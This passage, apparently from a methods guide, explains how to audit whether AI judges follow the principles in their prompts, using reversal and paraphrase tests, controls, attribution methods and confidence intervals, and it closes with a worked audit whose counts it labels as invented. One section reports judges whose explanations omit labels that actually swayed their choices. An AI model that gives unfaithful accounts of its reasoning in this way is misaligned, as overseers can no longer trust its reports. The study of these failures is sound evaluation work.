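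The biographies were much harder. Qwen was right on 78.3% of base versions but on all four versions in only 49.8% of families. Some of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers. A judge that was right 78.3% of the time and made unrelated errors would be right on all four versions in only about 38% of families. The last two columns are therefore more informative than the drop.

Uyar calls a failure on the reversal *underreaction* and a failure on either paraphrase *overreaction*. On the biographies, Qwen underreacted in 26.0% of families and overreacted in 10.4%, while Llama underreacted in 57.1% and overreacted in 22.5%. Both judges missed a change in meaning more often than they responded wrongly to a change in wording, even though they had two chances to overreact and only one to underreact in each family.

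Part of this difference comes from how the families were selected. A judge is more likely to get the base version right if its default already agrees with that version. Keeping only families where the judge got the base version right therefore favours cases where the reversal conflicts with the default and the paraphrases don't. This makes the underreaction rate a reasonable measure of neglect, but the comparison doesn't prove that wording has little effect. Paraphrases of a principle that opposed the judge's default might have changed more verdicts.

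Many failures also involved candidate order. Uyar showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's log-probabilities for each candidate. On the biographies, the two orders gave different winners for 29.2% of Qwen's prompts and 94.4% of Llama's. Uyar manually reviewed 50 failures for each judge and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to order. Only 15 of Qwen's were clear failures to follow the criterion.

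Order doesn't explain everything. Qwen's accuracy still fell by 21.7 points between the base version and the whole family when its verdicts didn't depend on order, compared with 28.5 points overall. Llama's verdicts nearly always depended on order, so its averaged verdicts rest on small differences. Even so, they mostly stayed the same under paraphrasing, and often under the reversal too. Llama failed on at least one paraphrase in 22.5% of families, while a judge choosing at random would have done so in 75%. Averaging over order seems to have left a weak but stable preference for one biography, which the rubric often failed to override.

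Asking the judges more forcefully to follow the criterion did not reliably help, and on the biographies it made Llama choose the first candidate 99.4% of the time. Newer and larger judges may do much better on all of these tests.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested rewording on a much larger group of judges, 25 models on 880 items. They used general instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?", instead of principles. Each item came with two wordings of its instruction, and the judge received each wording twice. They measured how often the judge's verdicts agreed across the two wordings, then subtracted how often they agreed when the prompt was identical.

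| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Checking whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the response people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers also analysed the results by company. In that analysis, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness were reliably larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important. The coherence loss is partly due to the scale, since a five-point rating can change more easily than a yes-or-no verdict. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

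These results can't show which judges follow their instructions, because the benchmark never changes the instructions' meaning. A judge that gave the same answer to everything would have perfect agreement. The results do reveal a problem with subtracting jitter. On coherence, Llama 3 8B repeated all its ratings on identical prompts, and its agreement fell 33.2 points after rewording. DeepSeek V4 Flash, in one of two set-ups, repeated only 63.0% of its ratings, and its agreement fell 0.2 points. The two judges agreed with themselves across wordings at similar rates, 66.8% for Llama and 62.8% for DeepSeek, but subtracting jitter makes DeepSeek seem far more stable.

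A short calculation shows why. Suppose a judge with two possible verdicts chooses A with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two repeat rates leaves:

excess flip rate = (p − q)²

If rewording moves a judge from always choosing A to never choosing it, the excess is 100%. If rewording moves the probability of choosing A from 0.70 to 0.30, the judge's usual verdict still reverses, but the excess is only 16%. A noisy judge can therefore change its usual verdict on many cases and still show a small excess.

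The result also depends on which prompt the researcher repeats. If the researcher repeats only the original wording, the excess becomes (q − p)(1 − 2p), which can be negative. For example, if a rewording makes a judge more certain and raises the probability of A from 0.80 to 1, the excess is −12 percentage points. Weng and colleagues repeated only the original policy, which may explain some of their negative values. The researcher should therefore repeat the paraphrased and meaning-changed prompts as well as the original.

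To handle noisy judges, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a result when the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts. An alternative is to compare p with q directly, using the judge's probabilities or repeated runs as described earlier. The set-up can also add noise. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent framework instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss from rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had not become more stable.

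### Reversing the numbers on a scale

Kim and colleagues reversed a scoring scale so that 1 meant "excellent". They kept the description of every level the same, so they largely avoided having to show that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than jitter in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30. The largest loss was 33.3 points, for Gemma-4-31B on a ten-point scale. On five-point scales, the losses ranged from zero to about 25 points.

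Qwen3.5-122B lost more agreement than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, so a larger model was not always more stable. On news summaries, six of the seven judges lost the least agreement on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and the most on coherence or relevance, which need a more general impression. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are more robust when judges can check them against something external. If they are right, F, the principle about factual errors, may be less sensitive to wording than N.

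They also tested whether it mattered which prompt was repeated. It made little difference for GPT-4o-mini on part of the news-summary set, where the loss was 25.2 points when they repeated only the normal-scale prompt and 23.4 when they averaged the repeat rates for both scales.

People rarely use 1 for the best score, so some of the loss may come from judges mixing up the direction of an unfamiliar scale. An ordinary paraphrase of a principle would not cause that confusion, so these figures may overstate how sensitive the judges are to everyday changes in wording. Researchers who have to use numerical scores can reduce the effect of scale direction by scoring each response both ways and averaging. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, mostly by a small amount, but it doubles the number of judge requests.

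## Ruling out other reasons for an unmoved verdict

A low r on divergent cases is good evidence of neglect only if the judge could apply the principle and the principle could have changed the verdict. A weak judge may be unable to tell which response a principle favours. A bug may keep the principle out of the prompt. If the judge is given several principles, another one may already have the same effect.

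### When the judge can't do the task

Bagaria and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, where always guessing the most common verdict scores 50%. The judge may have been reacting to the wording of the criteria, but the classifier could also have learned which criteria are harder to meet.

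To decide between these readings, the researchers ran the two experiments mentioned earlier, reversing the criterion in one and the response in the other.

| What the researchers reversed | Expected change of verdict | Opposite change | "Satisfied" both times | "Violated" both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion, for 1,000 responses by Gemma | 16.8% | Not counted | 0.8% | 82.4% |
| The criterion, for 1,000 responses by Llama | 32.2% | Not counted | 3.1% | 64.7% |
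| The response, for 493 pairs | 37.7% | 17.8% | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The results for the reversed criterion don't by themselves show neglect, even though they look like a severe case of it, because the judge also did poorly when the response was reversed. Reversing the response is a *positive control*, a test on which any working judge must change its verdict, and the judge did so correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. Based on the counts, it passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so about 60% of its individual verdicts were right, compared with 50% for random guessing. A judge this inaccurate would often fail to respond to a reversed criterion even if it took the criterion into account.

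The two experiments are also less comparable than they appear. When the researchers reversed the criterion, they counted every change of verdict as the expected one, so the comparable figure for reversed responses is the 56% given earlier, which counts changes in both directions. Verdicts still moved less when the criterion changed, which might suggest some neglect on top of the weakness, but part of this difference has another explanation. If a criterion requires the correct starting dose of a drug and its reversal requires a wrong dose, a response that gives no dose violates both, and the judge is right to answer "violated" each time.

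The control may have been faulty too. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the responses, and Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although they inspected the pairs by hand. Because either the judge or the responses can cause a control to fail, the researcher has to repeat it with better responses or a stronger judge before interpreting r.

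Stronger judges can also miss changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after edits that should have made no difference, but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%. The study compared the judges at thresholds that kept at least 90% of verdicts stable under harmless edits, and less strict thresholds might have revealed more responses. The study also plotted the flip rate after harmless edits beside the other flip rates. A positive control needs this comparison because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit would otherwise pass.

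### Testing the set-up with an easy principle

A second kind of control tests the set-up instead of the judge's ability. The researcher takes the same pairs and adds a closing question, such as "Do you have any other questions?", to one response in each. The principle is "choose the response that ends with a question", and its reversal is "choose the response that does not end with a question". Almost any judge can apply both, and neither requires it to accept anything objectionable. If the verdicts are the same under both, the most likely cause is a fault in the software.

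Twenty pairs are enough for a first check. If the judge changes its verdict on all 20, the true rate is probably at least 86% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it changes its verdict on only 12, the researcher should read some of the prompts exactly as the judge received them.

Several ordinary decisions can produce an unmoved verdict:

- The script may shorten long responses. *C3AI* cut every response to 250 words, which is harmless for many principles. For N, "choose the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user", the last sentence often decides the pair, and shortening could remove it from both responses.
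- The script may record a fixed verdict when it can't read the judge's answer. *Cherry-pick Override* counted a refusal and an answer that consisted of the word "None" as verdicts of one kind. This made little difference with two such answers in 285, but with 100 of them many verdicts would have looked stable.
- The script may leave the principle out, for example because a placeholder in the template has the wrong name. The flip rate then equals the jitter.

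Swapping the positions of the two responses detects position bias, but it can't replace the easy principle, because a judge that ignores N will still pick the response it prefers in either position.

### Principles that cover for each other

The *leave-one-out* method tests a principle by removing it from a constitution or rubric and counting the verdicts that change. It can mislead when principles overlap. Suppose a list contains N and also M, "choose the response that respects the user's right to make their own decisions". The table shows invented results for 100 pairs on which both principles require the response that the judge rejects by default.

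| Principles in the prompt | Verdicts on the required side |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| N only | 60 |
| M only | 60 |
| N and M | 62 |

Removing N from the full prompt changes two verdicts, and so does removing M. A researcher who tested them in this way would conclude that the judge neglects both, but removing both together changes 62 verdicts. (Overlap between principles is different from redundancy as defined earlier, where the principle agrees with the judge's own default.)

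*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has a clone, leave-one-out gives each one no credit, because its clone still does the work. Leave-one-out underestimated key contributors even in teams whose members did different parts of the job.

A common alternative is the *Shapley value*, which averages the effect of adding a principle over every order in which the principles could be added. With two principles, N comes either first or second:

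Shapley value of N = ½ × (60 − 0) + ½ × (62 − 60) = 31

M also gets 31, and together they account for all 62 changed verdicts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* uses Shapley values to assign credit to each check in a checklist. Overlap is a natural problem there because a response must pass every check. If two checks reject the same responses, removing only one of them doesn't change which responses pass.

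The Shapley value doesn't show this overlap, however, because a principle that moved 31 verdicts by itself and overlapped with nothing would also get 31. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of two identical models, which each get half the credit although either could be removed without loss. It is more informative to report both the effect of a principle on its own and the effect of removing it from the list. For N these are 60 and 2, which shows overlap. Values of 31 and 31 would suggest that N works independently of the other principles, while 2 and 31 would suggest that it works only in combination with them.

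Exact Shapley values also need a prompt for every possible subset of the list, or 32,768 prompts for 15 principles. Testing groups is much cheaper:

1. Run the judge with no principles, with the whole list, and with each principle alone.
2. Group the principles whose verdicts, when each is used alone, agree on most pairs.
3. Remove one group at a time from the list.
4. Within any group that matters, compare each principle's effect alone with its effect when removed.

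Principles in a list can also oppose each other. N might move 60 verdicts alone but only 10 beside "choose the most direct answer". This is neglect of N only if the list gives N priority. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gives an example in which response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting of the criteria and loses by the same margin under another, and the rubric permits both. The paper points out that better reasoning can't settle a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. The researcher can find such cases by removing the opposing principle and running the pairs again, but the person who wrote the list has to decide which principle comes first.

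### Cutting 58 principles to 15

*C3AI* shows one way to shorten a list of principles. The researchers had Llama-3-8B apply each of 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution separately to 300 pairs from a harmlessness dataset. They then linked the principles in a graph according to how closely their results correlated. They kept the 15 principles (26%) that did not duplicate others, stayed in the same cluster when they resampled the data, and had reasonably strong links.

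To compare the two lists, they trained one copy of an 8B Llama model with each, on 11,230 conversations.

| Safety test | Before training | Trained with 58 principles | Trained with 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |

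The short list kept the safety gains, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Removing any one of the other 43 principles from the long list would probably not have changed the results of these tests either, but training on the whole list clearly did.

Another possible reason, besides overlap, is that Llama-3-8B prefers harmless responses by default. In that case, almost any list about harmlessness would have produced similar labels. Training a model on labels made with "choose the better response" would test this, and training one on labels made with 15 randomly chosen principles would show whether the selection method mattered. The study did neither. It also compared the trained models' scores, not the judge's individual verdicts.

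Its results also show that a researcher can't identify overlap just by reading the principles. The list of 58 contained two principles with the same meaning, "Choose the response that is most harmless, helpful, and honest" and "Choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". Llama-3-8B used each to compare responses from the model trained on all 58 principles with responses from the untrained one. It preferred the trained model 57.7% of the time under one wording and 33.7% under the other, a gap too large to be chance with 300 questions. The 15 survivors also included four very similar principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures.

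### Asking the judge which response the principle favours

Suppose the judge passes the positive control, N is the only principle in the prompt, and the verdict on the lease pair from earlier still doesn't move. The judge may have misread N, or it may have recognised which response N favours and chosen the other one. A *comprehension check* can help to separate these explanations. In a new conversation, the researcher shows the judge the same pair and asks a question of fact:

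"Which response leaves the decision to the user: A, B, both or neither? Quote the words that show it."

The question shouldn't mention which response is better, and the conversation shouldn't include the earlier verdict, because the judge might try to be consistent with it. People have already labelled the pair, so the researcher can compare the answer with both the label and the verdict.

| Answer to the question | Verdict with N in the prompt | Likely explanation |
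|---|---|---|
| The response N requires | The response N requires | The judge understood N and followed it, or its default already agreed |
| The response N requires | The other response | The judge understood N and overrode it |
| The other response, both or neither | The other response | The judge misread N or missed the difference between the responses |
| The other response, both or neither | The response N requires | The verdict was right for some other reason |

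A judge that overrides a principle neglects it in the sense used here. A judge that misreads the principle also has a low r, but clearer wording may fix that.

The check needs its own controls. The judge should give the right answer on pairs where its verdict followed N, and answer "both" or "neither" on pairs where the responses don't differ in whether they follow N. Without these controls, a judge that always names the more cautious response would seem to understand N.

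### Judges that ruled against evidence they had listed

*Cherry-pick Override* applied this kind of check to fact-checking. A judge receives a claim and evidence, and labels the claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N95 use by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim conflicting, but a panel of three judges called it refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

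The instructions defined "conflicting" in detail, told the judge not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three worked examples. On 150 claims with this label, four more recent judges still chose one side between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time. The instructions did affect GPT-5.6 Terra, which chose a side on 29.3% of these claims under the full instructions, compared with 63.3% under a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels. Its net responsiveness was therefore (63.3 − 29.3) ÷ 63.3, or about 54%.

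To find out why the remaining verdicts didn't move, the study asked each judge in a new conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. In a separate two-step test, the judge first listed the evidence on each side, then received its own list and gave a verdict.

| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Recognised the conflict in those cases when asked separately | Chose a side after listing evidence against it |
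|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 29 of 44 | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 28 of 45 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | Check not valid | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | Check not valid | 13 of 37 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had ignored it. Where they had correctly chosen a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with the question. The study had decided in advance to discard the check for any judge that recognised fewer than 70% of the conflicts it had itself labelled as conflicting. This excluded gpt-oss-120b (56.4%) and Mistral Small 4 (53.8%), so the check can't show whether those two misread the evidence or overrode it.

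The last column is stronger evidence, because the judge gave its verdict with its own list of evidence in context. In these cases it had usually listed two items against the side it chose. Listing the evidence first was only a partial remedy, reducing one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer of them but also labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting, so much of the improvement came from using that label more freely.

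A judge that recognises a conflict when asked about it may not have taken it into account when giving its verdict. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers examined 20 of the claims, and there was none that both thought was conflicting. Some of the one-sided verdicts may have been defensible, for instance where the judge considered one piece of evidence much weaker. Uncertain labels matter less for a principle like N if several people have agreed on every required verdict.

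### What the judge's explanation can show

A simpler check is to ask the judge why it chose a response and see whether it mentions the principle. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether such explanations are reliable. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached invented labels to the two responses, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped them. They measured the shift, which is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first response under the two arrangements. They also counted how often the judge's brief explanation mentioned the label.

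| Label | Judge | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | GPT-4o | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Gemma-3-27B | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Factual | −3 | 46% |
| Black or white author | Gemma-3-27B | Factual | 0 | 25% |

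Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred stories labelled as new but never gave this as a reason. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity on factual questions, although the label hardly affected its choices. Averaged over all labels and judges, the labels shifted choices more on creative texts (about 23 points) than on factual ones (about 18), but explanations mentioned the label less often on creative texts (2%) than on factual ones (10%).

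These judges are old, and the prompt asked for a brief reason based on correctness and clarity, which may have discouraged them from mentioning anything else. The results still rule out using explanations as the only evidence of whether N changed a verdict, because neither citing N nor omitting it is proof either way.

A judge's explanation is more informative when it contradicts the verdict. If a judge writes "response A leaves the decision to the user, as the principle requires" and then chooses B, the explanation shows that the judge could identify the required response. If it chooses A instead, the same explanation may only be a justification for its default.

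They can also suggest where to look for a fault. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes two cases where a judge misapplied a written requirement. In one, a rubric required a programmer to merge similar software tests. GPT-5.4 noticed that some had been merged and marked the rubric as met, overlooking the repetitive tests that remained. In the other, an answer described a filter that blocks matches with public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the rubric as violated because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, though the rubric did not require that.

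The researcher can test each explanation with an edit. For the filter, they would add a sentence calling it a necessary safeguard and run the judge again several times. If the verdict changes, the judge was probably applying the extra requirement. Otherwise, the stated reason probably didn't decide the verdict, or at least not by itself.

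## A worked audit from raw counts to a conclusion

This audit and all its counts are invented. It tests one judge on the two example principles, F ("choose the response with fewer factual errors") and N ("choose the response that gives the facts and leaves the decision to the user").

### 1,000 ordinary pairs

The researcher takes 1,000 pairs from the judge's normal work, and three people label each pair under each principle. To keep the arithmetic simple, both principles require a definite choice on every pair. The judge sees each pair ten times with each of three instructions: the generic "Choose the better response", N, and F. Each set of ten runs shows the two responses five times in each order. A verdict counts if the same response wins at least nine of the ten runs, and every pair passes this check.

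| | N | F |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent pairs | 40 | 15 |
| Divergence rate, δ | 4% | 1.5% |
| Divergent pairs that moved to the required side | 12 | 13 |
| Verdicts that moved away from the required side | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate, excluding jitter | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Responsiveness, r | 30% | 87% |

The flip rates differ by one pair in 1,000, so someone who saw only those would think the judge treated the two principles alike.

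### Jitter of 2% hides both effects

Many tests run each prompt only once. If two runs of an identical prompt disagree on 2% of pairs, adding that noise to the flip rates above gives 3.15% for N and 3.25% for F, or about 32 changed verdicts each. Two runs without any principle would differ on about 20 pairs. By chance, a count that averages 32 typically falls between 21 and 42, and one that averages 20 typically falls between 11 and 29.

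The difference between N's flip rate and the jitter is 1.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.5. The interval includes zero, so N's effect is non-significant by the usual test, although N did change 12 verdicts. A non-significant result may be as compatible with an effect that matters as with no effect. Here the interval is consistent with an r for N anywhere from 0 to about 66%. For F it is consistent with any value of r, because even a judge that always followed F would change only 1.5% of verdicts.

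Many real judges have more jitter than this. In the full set of tests in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, four judges at temperature 0 had flip rates between 0.13% and 9.7%. Both effects are also smaller than the 2-point loss of agreement that Kim and colleagues used as a reference for practical importance.

### Intervals for 12 of 40 and 0 of 40

Looking only at the divergent pairs removes most of the noise. At 2% jitter, 40 pairs produce about one stray flip, compared with about 20 in the whole sample. But 40 pairs still give an imprecise estimate of r.

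A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of cases. For 12 of 40 it gives 16% to 44%. This formula is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If no verdict moves, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though r could still be above 0.

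Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which contains the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. With z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 of 40, the centre is 31.8% and the half-width is 13.7 points, so the interval is about 18% to 45%. For F's 13 of 15, it is 62% to 96%. The intervals don't overlap, so the judge probably follows F more often than N. But N's interval is wide enough that the judge could follow N less than one time in five or nearly half the time.

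A result of 0 of 40 pairs moving still allows a true r of about 7%, because at that rate the chance that none would move is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%. The more cautious two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows up to 8.8%. The researcher could say that the judge seldom follows the principle, but not that it never does.

### 400 built pairs for each principle

The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of divergent pairs grows, assuming 30% of them move. The last two columns show how many ordinary pairs people would have to label to find that many divergent ones.

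| Divergent pairs | 95% interval | Ordinary pairs needed for N (δ = 4%) | Ordinary pairs needed for F (δ = 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% to 45% | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 2,500 | about 6,700 |
| 200 | 24% to 37% | 5,000 | about 13,300 |
| 400 | 26% to 35% | 10,000 | about 26,700 |

The researcher chooses 400 because that gives a margin of error of at most 5 points, whatever r turns out to be. The researcher builds the pairs because that takes less work than finding them. For N, the researcher writes pairs like the lease example. For F, the response with more errors is longer and more polished, but a person can easily see the errors. Three people label each pair, and the researcher keeps those on which the judge's stable default is the response the principle rejects.

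People do the labelling because AI judges may share the tested judge's defaults, and a large panel of them doesn't solve this. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority verdict of 17 AI judges was wrong on 34% of test items from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

| | N | F |
|---|---|---|
| Built divergent pairs | 400 | 400 |
| Moved to the required side | 120 | 340 |
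| r | 30% | 85% |
| 95% interval | 26% to 35% | 81% to 88% |

The judge also passes two of the checks from the previous section. It changes its verdict on all 20 pairs of the easy test about closing questions. When asked in a new conversation which response leaves the decision to the user, it answers correctly on 252 of the 280 pairs where N didn't change its verdict. So the judge understood N in most of these cases but overrode it.

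The audit takes about 46,000 judge requests, not counting any paraphrase runs. At the average price Han and Kim paid, these would cost about $84. The audit also needs at least 8,400 judgments from people, which would cost far more.

### Counting cases instead of runs

Each built pair has ten runs with the principle, so N has 4,000 verdicts. Using n = 4,000 in the formula would give an interval of 28.6% to 31.4%, which is much too narrow. The ten verdicts on a pair are nearly the same verdict repeated, so they show little about how the judge would treat other pairs. The researcher should treat the ten as one *cluster*, a group of results that tend to agree because they share a source.

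Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, when results come in clusters:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

n is the total number of results, each s is a single result and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every two different results i and j from the same cluster. If results within a cluster tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. If all ten verdicts on each N pair agree, the clustered standard error is also about three times the one calculated by treating the 4,000 verdicts as independent.

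The easier solution is to reduce each pair to one result before calculating anything, as the audit does. Extra runs help detect jitter but can't replace extra pairs. In one of Miller's examples, running each question a second time reduces the variance (the squared standard error) by a third, and no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds.

Pairs that share a question can form clusters too. Every built pair in this audit has its own question, but if the researcher had written 100 questions and made four versions of each, the interval for N could be as wide as 22% to 40%, the same as for 100 pairs. When Ansari and colleagues compared rankings with and without criteria, each judge's 2,800 pairs came from only 100 questions, so an interval for the 91.5% agreement should treat each question as one cluster. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

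### Equivalence and a margin fixed in advance

The researcher also checks whether N's exact wording matters. On the 400 built pairs, two single runs with N disagree on 8 pairs (2%), and a run with N and a run with its paraphrase disagree on 12 (3%). The 1-point difference is not significant, but as with the ordinary pairs, that isn't enough to show that the wording has no effect.

An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, here 3 points, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3, the two wordings count as equivalent for this audit. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out an effect of 3 points or more and one to rule out an effect of −3 points or less.

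| Built pairs | Disagreements, identical repeat | Disagreements, paraphrase | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 1 point | −2.6 to 4.6 | Cannot tell |
| 400 | 8 | 12 | 1 point | −0.8 to 2.8 | Equivalent within 3 points |

The difference is the same in both rows and not significant in either, but only the larger sample rules out an effect of more than 3 points. The intervals are approximate, particularly with counts as low as 2 and 3, and they treat the two flip rates as independent even though both come from the same pairs. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which compares the results pair by pair and usually gives a narrower interval. For F, the paraphrase changes 11 verdicts and the interval is −1.0 to 2.5, so F's wordings are equivalent too.

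In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people rated each of 250 pairs of texts on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. Ordinary tests found no significant difference from 3 on any of eight measures. That is not evidence of equality, so the study also tested whether each measure was within 0.30 of 3, a margin it had fixed in advance, and all eight passed.

The margin has to be set before looking at the result, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin at which each of its null results would pass. It treats these margins as limits on the possible size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. One replication passed only with a margin of 0.43 standard deviations, and the study classifies that result as inconclusive.

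A researcher can base a margin on the size of effect that would change a decision, or on human disagreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets its margin as a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the variation among human annotators. To set a margin for a paraphrase, the researcher could measure how often two groups of people disagree when they label the same pairs under the same wording.

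The margin for the flip rate on ordinary cases also has to be smaller than δ. N can change at most 4% of ordinary verdicts, so with a 5-point margin the researcher would find "no important effect" even if the judge always followed N.

### Weighting built cases back to their natural frequency

Pooling the ordinary and built pairs would be a mistake. N moved 132 of the 1,400 pairs, or 9.4%, and F moved 353, or 25.2%, but these figures depend on how many pairs the researcher chose to build. The effect on ordinary work is δ from the ordinary sample multiplied by r from the built pairs:

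N: 4% × 30% = 1.2%

F: 1.5% × 85% = 1.3%

Both match the ordinary flip rates, which is some evidence that the built pairs resemble the natural ones.

Built pairs can also contain the wrong mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose half of the built pairs for N have a brief recommendation in the rejected response and half have a persuasive one. N moves 76 of the 200 brief ones (38%) and 44 of the 200 persuasive ones (22%). Among the 40 ordinary divergent pairs, 30 are of the brief kind and 10 of the persuasive kind, so the researcher weights the two rates accordingly:

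0.75 × 38% + 0.25 × 22% = 34%

The interval for this figure is about 29% to 39%, so N is still mostly neglected. It does not include the uncertainty in the weights, which come from only 40 pairs.

*Version Shift* shows how much the choice of cases can matter. It replaced the Gemma 3 judge with Gemma 4, and the new judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a set that included research proposals chosen because they were good or flawed. On 220 proposals chosen without regard to their flaws, the new judge was stricter by only 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero.

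### The decision table

The researcher fixes the following lines before the first run:

- δ is low if its whole 95% interval is below 10%, and high if the whole interval is above 10%.
- r is low if its whole interval is below 40%, and high if the whole interval is above 70%.
- A paraphrase is equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lies within 3 points either way. It matters if the whole interval is above 3.
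- Any other result is unclear.

The cutoffs for r lie on either side of 50%, so the rule gives no diagnosis for a judge that follows the principle about half the time. The cutoffs are a choice, and a developer who depends on a principle might require an r of 90%.

| δ on ordinary cases | r on divergent cases | Paraphrase | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Equivalent | The principle is redundant on ordinary cases, and the judge follows it when it matters |
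| Low | Low | Equivalent | The principle is redundant on ordinary cases, and the judge neglects it when it matters |
| High | High | Equivalent | The judge follows the principle, which changes many verdicts |
| High | Low | Equivalent | The judge neglects the principle, and this affects ordinary work |
| Any | High | Matters | The judge follows the principle, but some verdicts depend on the phrasing |
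| Any | Low | Matters | The judge reacts to new text more than to what the text requires |
| Low | Not measured | Any | The principle is redundant on these cases, but we cannot tell whether the judge would follow it |
| Unclear | High or low | Any | We can tell whether the judge follows the principle, but not how often that matters |
| Any | Unclear | Any | Cannot tell: test more divergent pairs |
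| Any | High or low | Unclear | The result for r applies only to the wording tested |
| Any | Any, but the judge fails the positive control | Any | Cannot tell: repair the set-up or use a stronger judge |

δ is low for both principles, at 4% for N (interval 3.0% to 5.4%) and 1.5% for F (0.9% to 2.5%). F fits the first row of the table because it is redundant on ordinary cases and followed when it matters. N fits the second because it is rarely at stake on ordinary cases and the judge mostly neglects it when it is. The 1,000 ordinary pairs alone would have left r unclear for both principles, since the intervals of 18% to 45% and 62% to 96% each cross one of the lines.

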